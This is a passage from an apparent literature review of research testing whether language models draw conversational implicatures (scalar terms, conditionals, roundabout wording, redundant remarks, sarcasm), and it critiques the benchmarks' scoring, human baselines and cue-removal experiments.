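To look for cues that give the answers away, they ran the test with half of each item missing. Given only the question, GPT-4 scored 49% without examples and 54% with five. Given only the reply, it scored 63% and 66%. They don't regard the reply-only scores as a flaw, since some replies make sense alone. "Let's hope so", for example, means yes to almost any question. They conclude that the test shows no sign of spurious cues. But a cue can also lie in how the question and reply pair up, as when a question mentions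 fingerprints and the reply mentions gloves. Deleting one half at a time can't detect cues of this kind.

### "Some", numbers and sarcasm side by side

More recent models have little trouble with "some" itself. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Thinking matched people on "some" in remarks from recorded conversations. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, tested "some" together with numerals, sarcasm and manner implicatures, which arise when a speaker says something in a roundabout way. Each of the 36 items has a short context, a remark and two readings. "I'm taking five courses" should mean exactly five, and "I've done some of it", about homework, should mean not all. Other items use plain wording such as "all", for which the literal reading is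 correct.

Twenty people averaged 92.1%. Two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 86.1% and 80.6%. Both got every numeral and every "some" or "all" item right, as the claim predicts. But GPT-4o-mini also got all the sarcasm right, and Gemini missed one sarcastic remark out of three. Sarcasm was the easiest type for people too, at 99%. Most of the models' errors were on roundabout wording, where Kang's percentages imply that GPT-4o-mini found the implied meaning in five of the nine remarks and Gemini in three.

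Whether a word or the situation triggers an implicature therefore doesn't explain which types the models got right in this test. They did well on sarcasm, which depends on the situation, but poorly on marked phrasing, which depends on wording. The evidence is thin, since most types had three items in each condition and the models showed no significant differences between types. The prompt also told the models what an implicature is before they answered. The sarcasm may have been easy because of cues in the text, as Kang points out that written sarcasm often comes with interjections, intensifiers and exaggeration.

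The division between word-triggered and situation-triggered implicatures is harder to keep when we consider more types. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?*, wrote 708 items by hand for eight types of implicature. These include particularised implicatures ("What happened to the roast beef?" "The dog is looking very happy."), scalar implicatures ("The water is warm."), indirect requests ("Do you know the time?") and several inferences that hearers draw without noticing. From "John and Jerry bought a piano", hearers infer that the two bought it together. From "John unpacked the picnic. The beer was warm", they infer that the beer was part of the picnic. This second inference feels automatic, but no word triggers it, and the hearer needs to know what people take on picnics. In "John walked into a house",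 the word "a" seems to suggest that the house was not John's. But Grice noticed that "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests that the finger was the speaker's, so even here the hearer has to know something about houses and fingers.

In their conference paper *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci (2026) object to scoring such items against a single correct answer. People vary a good deal in how they interpret implicatures, and a test with one right answer counts part of that variation as error. They argue that researchers need methods that compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. On this view, GPT-4o-mini's score of 86% matters less than whether its answers vary on the same remarks as people's do.

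### Conditional sentences

The word "if" shows how much the choice of a correct answer can matter. In logic, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50 euros" is false only if Paul mows the lawn and doesn't get the money, so he could still get it for some other reason. Most hearers nevertheless take the sentence to mean that he gets the money only if he mows, which linguists call the perfected reading. On most accounts this is a generalised implicature, because it comes with ordinary uses of "if" unless something blocks it. It is blocked in "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", because the hearer knows the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. Such sentences are called biscuit conditionals, after an early example about biscuits on a sideboard.

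Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 people and 25 models on both kinds in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They ran the models in October and November 2025. In a typical item, Mary has made her offer and the lawn is still unmown. Participants and models are asked whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got the money, and the expected answer is no. In the matching biscuit item, John is not hungry, and the expected answer is yes, there is pizza in the oven.

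People gave the expected answer to more than 88% of the lawn items and 57% of the pizza items. Models matched people on control items, where the context stated the facts, but did far worse on the lawn and pizza items. Most models fell into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the logical meaning of "if". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn items and 3% of the pizza items. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o-mini, read nearly every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn items and 17% of the pizza items. The language made almost no difference, and neither open weights nor training for reasoning predicted a model's score.

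Llama was near perfect on the routine inference and poor on the one that requires thinking about the situation. This pattern seems to fit the claim, but a model that applied one reading to every conditional would get similar scores without working out what Mary meant. The first group directly contradicts the claim, since it includes some of the most capable models of 2025 and they didn't draw the routine inference at all.

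How serious that failure is depends on the scoring. It is logically correct to reply that Mary's words don't settle whether Paul got paid, and a question that begins "Based on what Mary says" tends to invite that reply. Morosi and colleagues sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but the models' answers only into true and false, and then marked them against the expected reading. GPT-5 may understand what Mary's offer suggests without treating it as a fact about Paul. In that case it would differ from people in how it interpreted the question, but it would not necessarily be unable to draw the inference. Kou and colleagues have tested whether thinking pushes models towards the logical reading of "some" and "or". The pizza items raise Lombardi and Lenci's problem, because 43% of people's answers to them count as wrong.

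### Roundabout wording

Manner implicatures fall between the two kinds. The hearer notices that the speaker has avoided the plain way of saying something and wonders why. "The intruders caused the victims to die" suggests that they brought the deaths about indirectly, because otherwise "killed" would have been the obvious word. "I had the ability to fix it" suggests that the speaker didn't, whereas "I was able to fix it" suggests success. The inference disappears if the speaker switches to the plain form, so it is an exception to Grice's rule that implicatures survive rewording. But the hearer has to work out the extra meaning of "caused to die" by thinking of the alternative and a reason for avoiding it, whereas "not all" is arguably stored with the word "some".

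Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, tested seven open models on 96 pairs like the first example and 123 like the second. Cong measured surprisal, which is higher for text that a model assigns a lower probability. After "caused the victims to die", a model should assign lower surprisal to the reading "killed indirectly" than to "killed directly", and after "killed the victims" the order should reverse. In the stricter of two tests, Cong counted a pair as correct only if a model got both halves right, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time.

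No model got more than about 6% of the "caused to die" pairs right. On the "had the ability" pairs, RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, got 21% right, and the other six got none. Those six preferred the same reading after both sentences for at least 90% of pairs. In the other test, Cong scored each sentence separately, and the same six models got between 48% and 52% right. These scores are near chance because the sentence hardly affected which reading the models preferred, not because they were guessing.

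This test is harsh in one respect, because a model may already find "directly" much more likely than "indirectly", or "and I did" much more likely than "but I didn't", and a small effect from the sentence won't reverse the order. A more lenient test would measure whether "caused to die" raises the probability of the indirect reading at all. Still, Cong also asked models about such sentences directly, in prompts, and found no better evidence that they could distinguish the shades of meaning. The models had at most a few billion parameters, and most had no training in following instructions.

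Results differ for a much newer model. Ginige Batlle and Rohde, in *Expectations in implicatures*, compared 35 people with ChatGPT 5.2 on manner and scalar implicatures, and varied the question before the remark. In one manner item, Ethan says that John's haircut looks like someone went at his head "with electric-powered cutting implements", after Sofia asks either whether the haircut is any good or whether there is anything new with John. In the scalar items, Manu says that Toby's house is small, after Jeanne asks either whether it is tiny or whether Manu has been there. The first question in each pair brings to mind what the speaker could have said instead.

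People drew both kinds of implicature more often after the first question, and by a similar amount. ChatGPT did so too, but the question strongly affected its reading of manner and only slightly affected its reading of "small". On the scalar items it behaved like a listener on Levinson's account, with a reading that comes with the word and changes little with context. In that sense the model is more dependable where the wording carries the inference, whereas people adjust the word-triggered meaning to the conversation as well. Ginige Batlle and Rohde conclude that the model's expectations rest on surface cues. The design leaves some doubt, because drawing the inference meant answering yes in the manner items and no in the scalar ones, so a tendency to say yes would affect the two types differently. The 59 runs of ChatGPT are also repeated answers from one system, which makes them look more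 consistent than answers from 59 people would.

### Probabilities, questions and options

Cong measured probabilities, Morosi and colleagues read written answers, and Kang did both. In Kang's tests, GPT-Neo scored 44% and RoBERTa 56% on surprisal, while the two models that answered questions scored 81% and 86%. Kang takes this as a sign that probabilities don't capture pragmatic ability. But the models that answered questions, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are far newer and stronger than GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, so the gap could come from the models, the method, or both.

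Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did separate them, by scoring the same six models in several ways. The models were three sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The test used 60 pairs of a weaker and a stronger word, with 100 sentences for each pair. People infer "not all" from "some" much more often than "not hot" from "warm", which linguists call scalar diversity. A model that understands these words as people do should therefore draw the inference more often for some pairs than for others.

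Cho first compared probabilities directly, testing whether the model finds "The movie is not excellent" more probable than "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". Cho then asked the model whether one can conclude from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent, and compared how likely it was to say yes to this and to the same question about "excellent". In a third test, the model saw both conclusions and had to choose 1 or 2.

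The three methods gave three different results for Qwen2. The models almost never preferred "not excellent" when measured by direct probability, and their results varied little between word pairs. Their answers to the yes-or-no question mostly followed a gradient across the pairs, as people's do. They often scored close to 100% when given two options and gave the same answer for every pair, so the most accurate condition showed no scalar diversity. Direct probabilities and answers to questions agreed only weakly, with correlations mostly below 0.25 and some below zero. The direct measure did show a gradient for Flan-T5, so neither direct measurement nor questioning is better for every model.

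Some of these results are easy to explain. "The movie is good. The movie is excellent" is a natural way to keep praising a film, while "The movie is not excellent" is a slightly odd second sentence, so the direct measure may reflect how people continue reviews more than what "good" implies. In the two-option version, "excellent" doesn't follow from "good", and the strictly logical answer, that neither option follows, isn't available. A model can therefore choose "not excellent" by elimination without drawing the inference. The prompts also always list the "not" sentence as option 1, so a model that always answers "1" would score 100% with a perfectly flat line, which is what several Qwen2 conditions look like. Hu and colleagues shuffled their options to rule this out.

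Multiple-choice testing can lower a model's score. When Ruis and colleagues had OpenAI's text-davinci-002 pick between the two versions of a sentence, its score on the same items fell from 71% to between 49% and 59%, depending on how they labelled the options. They also found that worked examples mainly taught instruction-trained models the answer format. One example raised a Cohere model from 60% to 73%, and examples with random labels did just as well. Part of the apparent lack of pragmatic ability at 60% was therefore a failure to answer in the expected form. *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) scores its 708 items by multiple choice, by probability and by open answers, so its results should show which differences between implicature types hold across methods.

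### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The human scores are also open to question. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers tend to overestimate people and underestimate models. They criticize a 2024 study by Dentella and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the conditionals study. The 2024 study reported that people answered 90% of its short puzzles correctly, such as ones about who kissed whom, and did better than models.

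Rakshit and colleagues gave the same puzzles to 120 new people. Those who could reread the text while answering scored 85%, and those who saw the question only after the text had disappeared scored 73%. Part of the original 90% came from two very easy attention checks that Dentella and colleagues had included in the average. GPT-4 scored higher than the people who couldn't reread, and o1-mini and GPT-5 scored higher than those who could. Llama-2-70B had done worse than people when it wrote out its answers, but its probabilities favoured the correct answer on every item. Rakshit and colleagues also had new judges review 840 written model answers. Using a threshold of 80% agreement, the judges found that the original coders had marked 191 correct answers as wrong and 54 wrong answers as correct.

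Many of the puzzles ask about kissing, hugging or greeting. If Mary kissed Alice, a reader can reasonably suppose that somebody kissed Mary, but the expected answer is that nobody did. Both people and the weaker models made more mistakes on these items, so the test penalised them for a sensible inference.

The point about rereading hardly applies to the tests of implicature, because the texts are a line or two long, and in the conditionals study they stayed on the screen while people answered. The point about attention checks applies to Kang, though the effect is tiny. The mean of 35.9 correct answers equals 92.1% only if the total is 39, which includes three checks. Without them, people scored about 91.4%. In an implicature test, people usually gain marks for sensible inferences rather than lose marks, because the inference is the expected answer.

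The objection about coding applies to the conditionals study. Dentella and colleagues marked wrong an answer saying that the context did not provide enough information to tell, which is what a logically careful model would say about Paul and his 50 euros. But Llama's perfect score doesn't show that probabilities generally reveal hidden ability. In Cho's test, Qwen2 did much worse when measured by probability than when asked a question. The results most likely differ because the puzzles end in a plain yes or no, whereas Cho compares whole sentences, which may vary in naturalness for other reasons.

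An overestimated human average also can't easily explain a difference between the two types within one test. Ruis and colleagues used the same twenty people and the same scoring for both, and GPT-4 scored about two points below them on word-triggered replies such as "Some" and nearly 12 below on situation-triggered replies such as "I've gotta get up early". To explain the difference, the human average would have to be inflated for the situation-triggered replies but not for the word-triggered ones.

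## Experiments that change the context or remove the cues

Researchers have altered the input of pragmatic tests to see what models react to. They have put the same question into different scenes, changed worked examples that a model might be copying, removed the conversation entirely, and added words that suggest sarcasm where there is none.

### One question in many scenes

On its own, "Have you done your homework?" is a request for information. If a stern father asks it while his daughter is gaming, he means that she should stop and do her homework. A panicked student who asks her classmates this means that she hasn't done hers. *DRInQ*, published in May 2026, places each of 300 everyday questions in several scenes without changing the wording.

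In each item, the model reads a scene and chooses among five comments that the speaker might be implying. In one scene, a timid house guest asks a host who is sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The correct answer is "Please close the window." The wrong answers are that the host should put on a jacket, that the host did something cruel, that the guest is offering to turn on the heater, and the plain reading, that the guest only wants to know whether the host feels cold. The first three wrong answers come from other scenes that use the same question. A model that gave each question one fixed meaning would get most items wrong.

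On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%. People averaged 88%, and guessing would give 20%. The models clearly use the scene, since they score about three times chance, but they do much worse than people. Twelve models were tested, all from 2025 or earlier, and having them write a justification before choosing changed ten of the twelve scores by two points or less.

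The size of that gap depends on how the researchers made the items. They had GPT-4o expand 30 hand-picked questions to 300. For each question, they gave GPT-4o an intention, such as scolding or offering, and had it write a scene in which the question would serve that intention, along with the comment the speaker would be implying. Sixty-two people answered the items, with five people answering each one. The researchers kept the 819 items on which at least four of the five agreed. They used the majority's choice as the correct answer, even where GPT-4o had intended another. The 400 hard items are those where people agreed less with the models or disagreed with the comment GPT-4o had written.

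Picking items partly because models get them wrong automatically lowers the models' scores. The human score has the opposite problem. At least four out of five people chose the correct answer on every item, so if the 88% is an average over those same people, it could not have been below 80%. New participants would probably score lower. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set of 819 items, which would put it only six or seven points behind people if they average about the same there as on the hard items.

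The paper's figures for GPT-4o also conflict. The introduction calls it the best model, with 76% on the hard items, but the results table gives it 62% and ranks o3 first. The 62% is the safer figure because it is reported with a margin of error, alongside eleven other scores from the same test. The 82% for the full set comes from a separate experiment on prompts, which may have used a different set-up. GPT-5-Nano scored 41% on the full set in that experiment but 45% on the hard items in the main one, and a model is unlikely to do worse on an easier set under the same set-up.

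### Reading too much into a remark

The models' typical mistakes on these items were non-literal readings. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People chose "Please lower the volume", while the model chose "I apologize for not considering your love for music."

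The researchers describe two tendencies behind such errors. Models attribute hostile motives where people give the speaker the benefit of the doubt, and they put too much weight on a single detail, such as "confidently" or "sheepish". An account based on surface cues fits these errors better than a purely literal bias does. "Sheepish" is a conspicuous word that often goes with apologies, and a model that reacts to it whether or not it matters here would choose the apology. A literal bias predicts neither tendency, since a literal reader would take the parent's request at face value and get the item right.

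The item selection also weakens this finding. The majority agreed with GPT-4o's intended comment on only 27% of the hard items, compared with 94% of the rest, so most of the hard scenes failed to convey what GPT-4o meant. The sheepish parent looks like one of these, since GPT-4o probably added the expression and the earlier refusal to make the question sound like an apology. A model that chooses the apology has correctly guessed the scene's purpose but misjudged what an ordinary listener would conclude. A model that always recovered GPT-4o's intention would score 27% on the hard items. GPT-4o itself scored 62%, so it must have chosen the majority's answer over its own intended comment on at least 35% of them.

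The paper doesn't count how many of the models' errors are over-readings and how many are literal, so these examples show only that over-reading happens. A different kind of test in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) gave a similar result. A language model judged whether remarks violated assumptions based on Grice's maxims. Unlike people, it found violations in almost all the remarks, and it judged fewer than one in ten of even the baseline remarks to be free of them. A listener who finds violations this often will look for hidden meanings where there are none.

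If models could easily stop over-reading, instructions should help. The researchers tried one prompt that told models not to assume malice without support from the scene, and another that told them to ignore details with no clear bearing on the question. A third had them work out the plain meaning of the question, then ask how the scene changed it, then choose an answer. All three helped the smaller models, the third most of all. GPT-5-Nano rose from 41% to 73% on the full set and GPT-5-Mini from 71% to 81%. The larger models hardly changed. Instructions may not be able to fix their remaining errors, or the majority answers on those items may be debatable.

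GPT-4o also overdid the scenes it wrote. For comparison, 16 people wrote scenes for 64 combinations of question and intention. Readers were more likely to infer the intended comment from the people's scenes, but more often judged GPT-4o's scenes to be more original. Asked to turn "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" into an insult, one person wrote about a husband asking his wife this after a failed home-cooked meal. GPT-4o wrote about a grown-up child mockingly asking a parent after seeing a messy dining area, implying that the parent can't manage the house.

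Surface cues in the scene could still help a model on this test, because keeping the question fixed removes cues only from the question. In the homework example, "gaming" in the scene is related to "Stop playing" in the correct comment, and a model could match the two without using any knowledge about fathers and daughters. Hu and colleagues ran a version of PragMega with scrambled scenes, but the researchers did not do this for their test, so they can't rule out such matching.

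### Mentioning the obvious

In the examples above, models reacted too strongly to a conspicuous detail. Another experiment tested how they interpret a remark with no conspicuous detail. In the scenario, Mary, a journalist, often goes to restaurants after her interviews. Yesterday she went to a Chinese place and ran into her friend David on the way out. Later David tells a mutual friend, "I ran into Mary leaving that Chinese place. She ate there!"

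Almost everyone who goes to a restaurant eats there, so David has told his friend nothing new, which breaks Grice's maxim of quantity. A hearer can make sense of the remark by supposing that eating is unusual for Mary, who perhaps normally just has a drink. Linguists call this an atypicality inference. It depends on what people know about restaurants and on the expectation that speakers don't state the obvious, rather than on the meaning of any word in "She ate there!"

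In an earlier experiment, people rated how often Mary usually eats when she goes to a restaurant, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average was 86 when David didn't mention eating and 72 when he did. When the story said beforehand that Mary dislikes eating out, the remark was informative and the rating hardly changed. People also didn't lower their rating when David said instead that Mary "got to see their kitchen".

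Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg (2024), in *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*, gave the same 24 stories to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. No model lowered its rating after the redundant remark. GPT-3.5 went from 94 to 97 and Llama 3 from 88 to 95, but neither rise was statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4 and Llama 3 rated the activity as significantly more frequent after the remark. When explaining their ratings, the models took the remark as confirmation in 29% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. They reasoned that since David mentions Mary eating, she must usually do so, which people rarely did.

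GPT-4 seemed to improve when the prompt included two worked examples that gave lower ratings and explained them by unusual habits. Its average rating fell from 96 to 84 after the redundant remark but stayed at 95 after the remark about the kitchen, much as people's ratings do, and 66% of its explanations mentioned an unusual habit. GPT-3.5 also gave lower ratings, but it lowered them after the kitchen remark too, so it had probably learned only to give lower ratings.

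Kurch and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4 had understood the examples or was copying them. In one version, only one of the two examples contained a redundant remark, and the other contained a remark like the one about the kitchen. To do well, GPT-4 had to work out which example applied to each new story. Its rating now fell only to 92 after redundant remarks and to 95 after remarks like the one about the kitchen. The difference was no longer significant.

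In another version, the examples paired a 100% rating with a contradictory explanation that the activity was unusual for the person. When the explanation only asserted this, GPT-4 reproduced the contradiction most of the time. When it explained that the remark implied a change from normal habits, GPT-4 copied it less than half the time. Otherwise GPT-4 dropped or rejected the idea, often arguing that the remark served another purpose and did not imply anything unusual.

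Kurch and colleagues attribute GPT-4's improvement to shallow pattern matching based on these results. The copied contradictions support this explanation. The rejections suggest something slightly different, because a model that argues against an example isn't just copying it. GPT-4 doesn't seem to treat stating the obvious as odd, so nothing prompts it to draw the inference. The tests are also harsher than they look, because worked examples are meant to be imitated and mixing two kinds halves the number that demonstrate the inference. People might also follow contradictory examples if they took them as instructions, but Kurch and colleagues didn't test people on these versions.

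Their last experiment split the inference into steps and tested each one separately. When asked whether David's words contained anything redundant, GPT-4 identified the redundancy in 18 of the 24 stories, and in all 24 when told that there was one. When asked why a speaker would bother to say it, GPT-4 mostly gave general reasons such as emphasis. But when the prompt stated that eating is a normal part of going to a restaurant and that the remark must therefore contain something new, GPT-4 suggested an unusual habit in 20 stories. So it had the knowledge about restaurants and could often finish the inference, but it didn't treat the redundancy as a reason to look for a meaning unless prompted.

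Many people don't draw the inference either. In *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) asked participants to explain their ratings. About 46% of the explanations showed the inference, while 39% described normal behaviour. The share showing the inference ranged from 15% to 71% depending on the story, and people who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning drew it more often. In *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, Liu and Demberg (2026) simulated a listener who first tries the literal reading, finds that it adds nothing, and searches for an explanation until one fits or the listener gives up. Setting the simulated listener's persistence from each participant's reasoning score improved the predictions of who would draw the inference. This fits Sperber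 and Wilson's view that such inferences take effort. A language model that doesn't draw the inference therefore resembles a large minority of people, although no group of people would produce the rises in ratings that the language models did.

There seems to be no replication of the 2024 result on newer models. Papers by the same research group in November 2026 still cite it as the current finding without rerunning the experiment. The closest newer test, *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026), reverses the situation and tests whether models expect something surprising when the context signals a surprise. After "Mary is a surprising person", people find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel, at least by the end of the sentence.

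Language models' next-word probabilities did not reverse in this way. "Fork" became more likely after "surprising" but stayed less likely than "shovel". GPT-5 and two Qwen models that reasoned before rating how well each word fitted did prefer the fork, but only when given the word "surprising" or something equally explicit. People also expect news after the form "What she was digging the hole with was ...", which signals that the tool is the point. In that condition the models' reasoning summaries almost never mentioned the form as a cue, and 88% of the summaries concluded that the fork did not fit. When the only hint was that someone had bothered to send a text message about the price of some socks, none of the models that reasoned preferred a surprising price to an ordinary one. The comparison is rough, because the human evidence is reading times and the models gave ratings. Still, it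 suggests that in 2026 models could follow a word that signals news but had trouble with the unspoken expectation that people speak because they have something to say, which the example of Mary's meal also depends on.

### Hiding the conversation

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise an implicature without seeing the remark that implies it, and whether it would give up the implied belief after the speaker cancelled the implicature. Their dataset, ImplicatureX (July 2026), has 271 items. In one, Bo asks Aya whether she needs help with anything, and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This implies that Cai needs Bo to buy drinks. Aya then cancels the implicature by adding, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

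They define three measures. Let b be the implied belief, c the context, u the remark that implies b, and u× the remark that cancels it. P is the probability that a model assigns to b being true when asked whether b is a true or false interpretation of the exchange.

- Recognition: P(b | c, u) > P(not b | c, u). After the remark, the model finds the belief more likely true than false.
- Cancellation: P(b | c, u) > P(b | c, u, u×). The cancelling remark lowers the probability.
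- Belief update: both of these hold for the same item.

For the control, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed both c and u and asked the model to judge from its existing knowledge whether b was true. The table gives the percentage of beliefs that two models and people accepted, but no one tested people on the control. The discourse items come from newspaper articles, in which one sentence implies a conclusion that the reader must infer. The recorded conversations are telephone calls.

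| Type of item | Items | People | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking, text hidden | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 46 | 100 | 83 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Discourse | 31 | 90 | 84 | 45 | 94 | 71 |
| Short written dialogues | 144 | 91 | 81 | 44 | 77 | 88 |
| Recorded conversations | 50 | 78 | 44 | 20 | 60 | 64 |

The paper describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as matching people on "some" and on discourse. This is generous for "some", where the model scored 83% and people scored 100%, though the older Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters also scored 100%. On discourse, GPT-5.4 Thinking and people differed by two items out of 31. On recorded conversations, most of the large models accepted fewer than half of the implied beliefs.

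With the remark hidden, Llama 3.3 still recognised every "some" implicature. But the belief it had to judge was a sentence such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", which is true of almost any tax, so common sense is enough to accept it. The recognition score on these items therefore can't show whether a model draws the inference, and the control doesn't show that Llama has memorised "some means not all". GPT-5.4 Thinking accepted fewer of these beliefs after reading the remark (83%) than without it (96%), possibly because it took "some" in its logical sense once it had a sentence to interpret.

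Elsewhere the two models differ. GPT-5.4 Thinking accepted nearly twice as many beliefs when it could read the discourse items and written dialogues as when it couldn't, and more than twice as many for the recorded conversations, so it was using the text. Llama 3.3 accepted more of the beliefs about the dialogues with the text hidden than with it shown, so its 77% is very weak evidence that it understood them.

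The design also rewards agreement, because the correct answer in the recognition test is always "true". The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 accepted 70% of the beliefs from recorded conversations, far more than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it accepted 92% of them without reading the conversations. The smallest Qwen 3 model accepted nothing in either condition and scored zero on every type. GPT-5.4 usually refused to endorse an interpretation that was only suggested, so its 44% on recorded conversations is not quite "near chance", which implies guessing. Some refusals are reasonable. In one of these items, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", and the implied belief is that they play golf near home. It was easier for people to score well on this measure, because an item counted as recognised if they rated it above their own average, and half of the items they rated included a cancelling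 remark, which lowered that average.

The cancellation scores have a similar problem. On recorded conversations, people lowered their belief after the cancelling remark in 92% of cases, compared with 84% for Qwen 3 32B with thinking on and only 36% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For open models, the researchers could read the exact probability and counted even the slightest fall. For OpenAI's models, they had to sample ten answers and count how many were "true". If all ten are already "false" before the cancelling remark, the count can't fall and the model fails the item. This probably explains why GPT-5.4 Thinking reached only 50% even when the speaker explicitly denied the implicature.

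The strictest score combines both measures. On the written dialogues, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Qwen 3 each made the full belief update in 76% of cases, compared with 90% for people. On recorded conversations, they made it in 34% and 40% of cases respectively, compared with 72% for people. People also did worse on the recorded conversations, but the models' scores fell much more. Recorded speech is harder to follow, and its implicatures are less clear-cut. Unlike the written dialogues, it was not composed to illustrate implicatures, so it may also contain fewer cues to the answer.

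### Planting signs of sarcasm

Hiding the text can show that a model doesn't need it, but not which features of the text the model relies on when it has it. Researchers can find those features by adding or deleting one at a time. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, August 2026) did this for sarcastic image captions. It took 1,000 images that people had posted with sarcastic captions and gave each image two more captions, one describing it literally and one describing a different but similar-looking image. The description of the other image clashes with the picture, as sarcasm often does, but the clash isn't meant to convey anything. A model that equates sarcasm with mismatch will label both that caption and the original one sarcastic.

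The researchers then edited the captions, removing possible cues from the sarcastic ones and adding cues to the others. The cues were words such as "ironic", features of social-media style such as hashtags and "lol", and claims about writing in the image. Three judges checked 150 of the edits that added cues and found that the correct label stayed the same in 94% of them.

LLaVA-v1.6, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, correctly labeled 86% of the mismatched captions as not sarcastic. Its accuracy on these captions fell to 40% when the researchers added words such as "ironic", to 51% when they added hashtags and similar cues, and to 9% when they added a false claim about writing in the image. In one example, a model identified the amusing contrast between formal clothes and a beach, but labeled the caption sarcastic only after the researchers added "lol". Two other models, InternVL2.5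 and Idefics2, barely changed their answers when cues were added, but only because they answered "no" to nearly every caption and missed about nine in ten of the sarcastic ones.

These models are small, so the results for a larger one matter more. Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion parameters, correctly classified 86.5% of the sarcastic and mismatched captions, about the same as the human annotators at 85.8%. Planted hashtags hardly affected it, but its accuracy on mismatched captions fell from 86% to 24% when the researchers planted words such as "ironic", and to 64% when they planted false claims about the image. Removing cues from the sarcastic captions lowered its accuracy by only about five points. The model could recognise sarcasm without the cues, but a single planted word could make it label a caption sarcastic when it wasn't.

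How serious this is depends on how a reader should treat such a word. Someone who writes "how ironic" under a picture is telling readers how to take it, and a person might reasonably go along with that even if the picture doesn't fit. The judges decided whether an edit changed the correct label, but Mukhametsharip and colleagues don't report how well people classify edited captions without seeing the originals. Only 19 of the sarcastic captions contained cue words that could be removed, so the effect of removing them is uncertain.

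Comparisons between the three types of caption are weaker evidence than comparisons before and after an edit. A simple classifier given only the captions distinguished the types with 99.6% accuracy, because people had written the sarcastic ones as social-media posts and models had written the rest as descriptions. This difference in style may also explain why three of the four small models did better with the image removed. The advantage disappeared for all three on images from another part of the source collection, and Qwen3-VL did much better with the image than without it.

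The method transfers to text better than the numerical results. Two of the three types of cue are ordinary words and punctuation, which a researcher could add to a written story without changing anything else. Sravanthi and colleagues ran a similar test with misleading hints, which lowered the scores of 2024 text models by about 20 points. But a model that reads a caption has to work out the situation from an image, and may rely on the words because it interprets images poorly. A written story describes the situation in words, so a text model has better evidence to weigh against a planted cue. The largest effect for the small models came from false claims about writing in the image. Those claims tested whether the model checked the image, and they have no close equivalent in text. How far a planted "ironic" would mislead a strong text model of 2026 remains an open question.

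### What hidden inputs and planted cues can prove

If a model answers an item correctly with the conversation hidden, the item doesn't require the inference it was meant to test. But this doesn't prove that the model ignored the conversation when it was shown. A person who had never seen the exchange about taxes would also say that not all places charge a lot, but could still draw the inference on hearing "some places".

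GPT-5.4 Thinking was right on 84% of the discourse items with the text and 45% without it, so reading the text must have corrected its answer on at least 39% of them. The control doesn't show how it answered the remaining items. Even on that 39%, the model may have used a cue in the text instead of the meaning. ImplicatureX has no items where the correct answer is "false", and an experimenter would also need these to rule out a general tendency to agree. It would also help to hide the context and the remark separately, as Ruis and colleagues did with questions and replies.

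Planting a cue gives stronger evidence of a cause. If only the cue changes, the meaning stays the same, and the answer flips, then the cue changed the answer. This proves that the cue can influence the model, but not that the model's correct answers normally depend on it. Deleting cues tests that dependence. For Qwen3-VL, the two tests gave very different results. The planted cues suggested that the model recognises sarcasm by its vocabulary, but its performance fell only slightly when the cues were removed, which is evidence against that explanation.

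All these tests also need human results on the altered items. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) points out that researchers often take a model's sensitivity to content as proof that it isn't really reasoning, because they assume people reason differently. Studdiford and Lupyan tested people and models on the same common-sense problems and argue that the two share mechanisms. If a planted "ironic" also misled people, the result would be weak evidence of a defect peculiar to models.

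None of the four datasets combines a changed scene with a planted cue. The sheepish parent would be a good place to start. An experimenter could add "with a sheepish expression" to scenes where the expression is irrelevant to the question, check that people's answers stay the same, and see whether the models' answers shift towards an apology. Adding or removing the parent's earlier refusal in the same items would show whether the models also follow changes that do affect people's answers.

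## Sarcasm in psychological tests and in labelled posts

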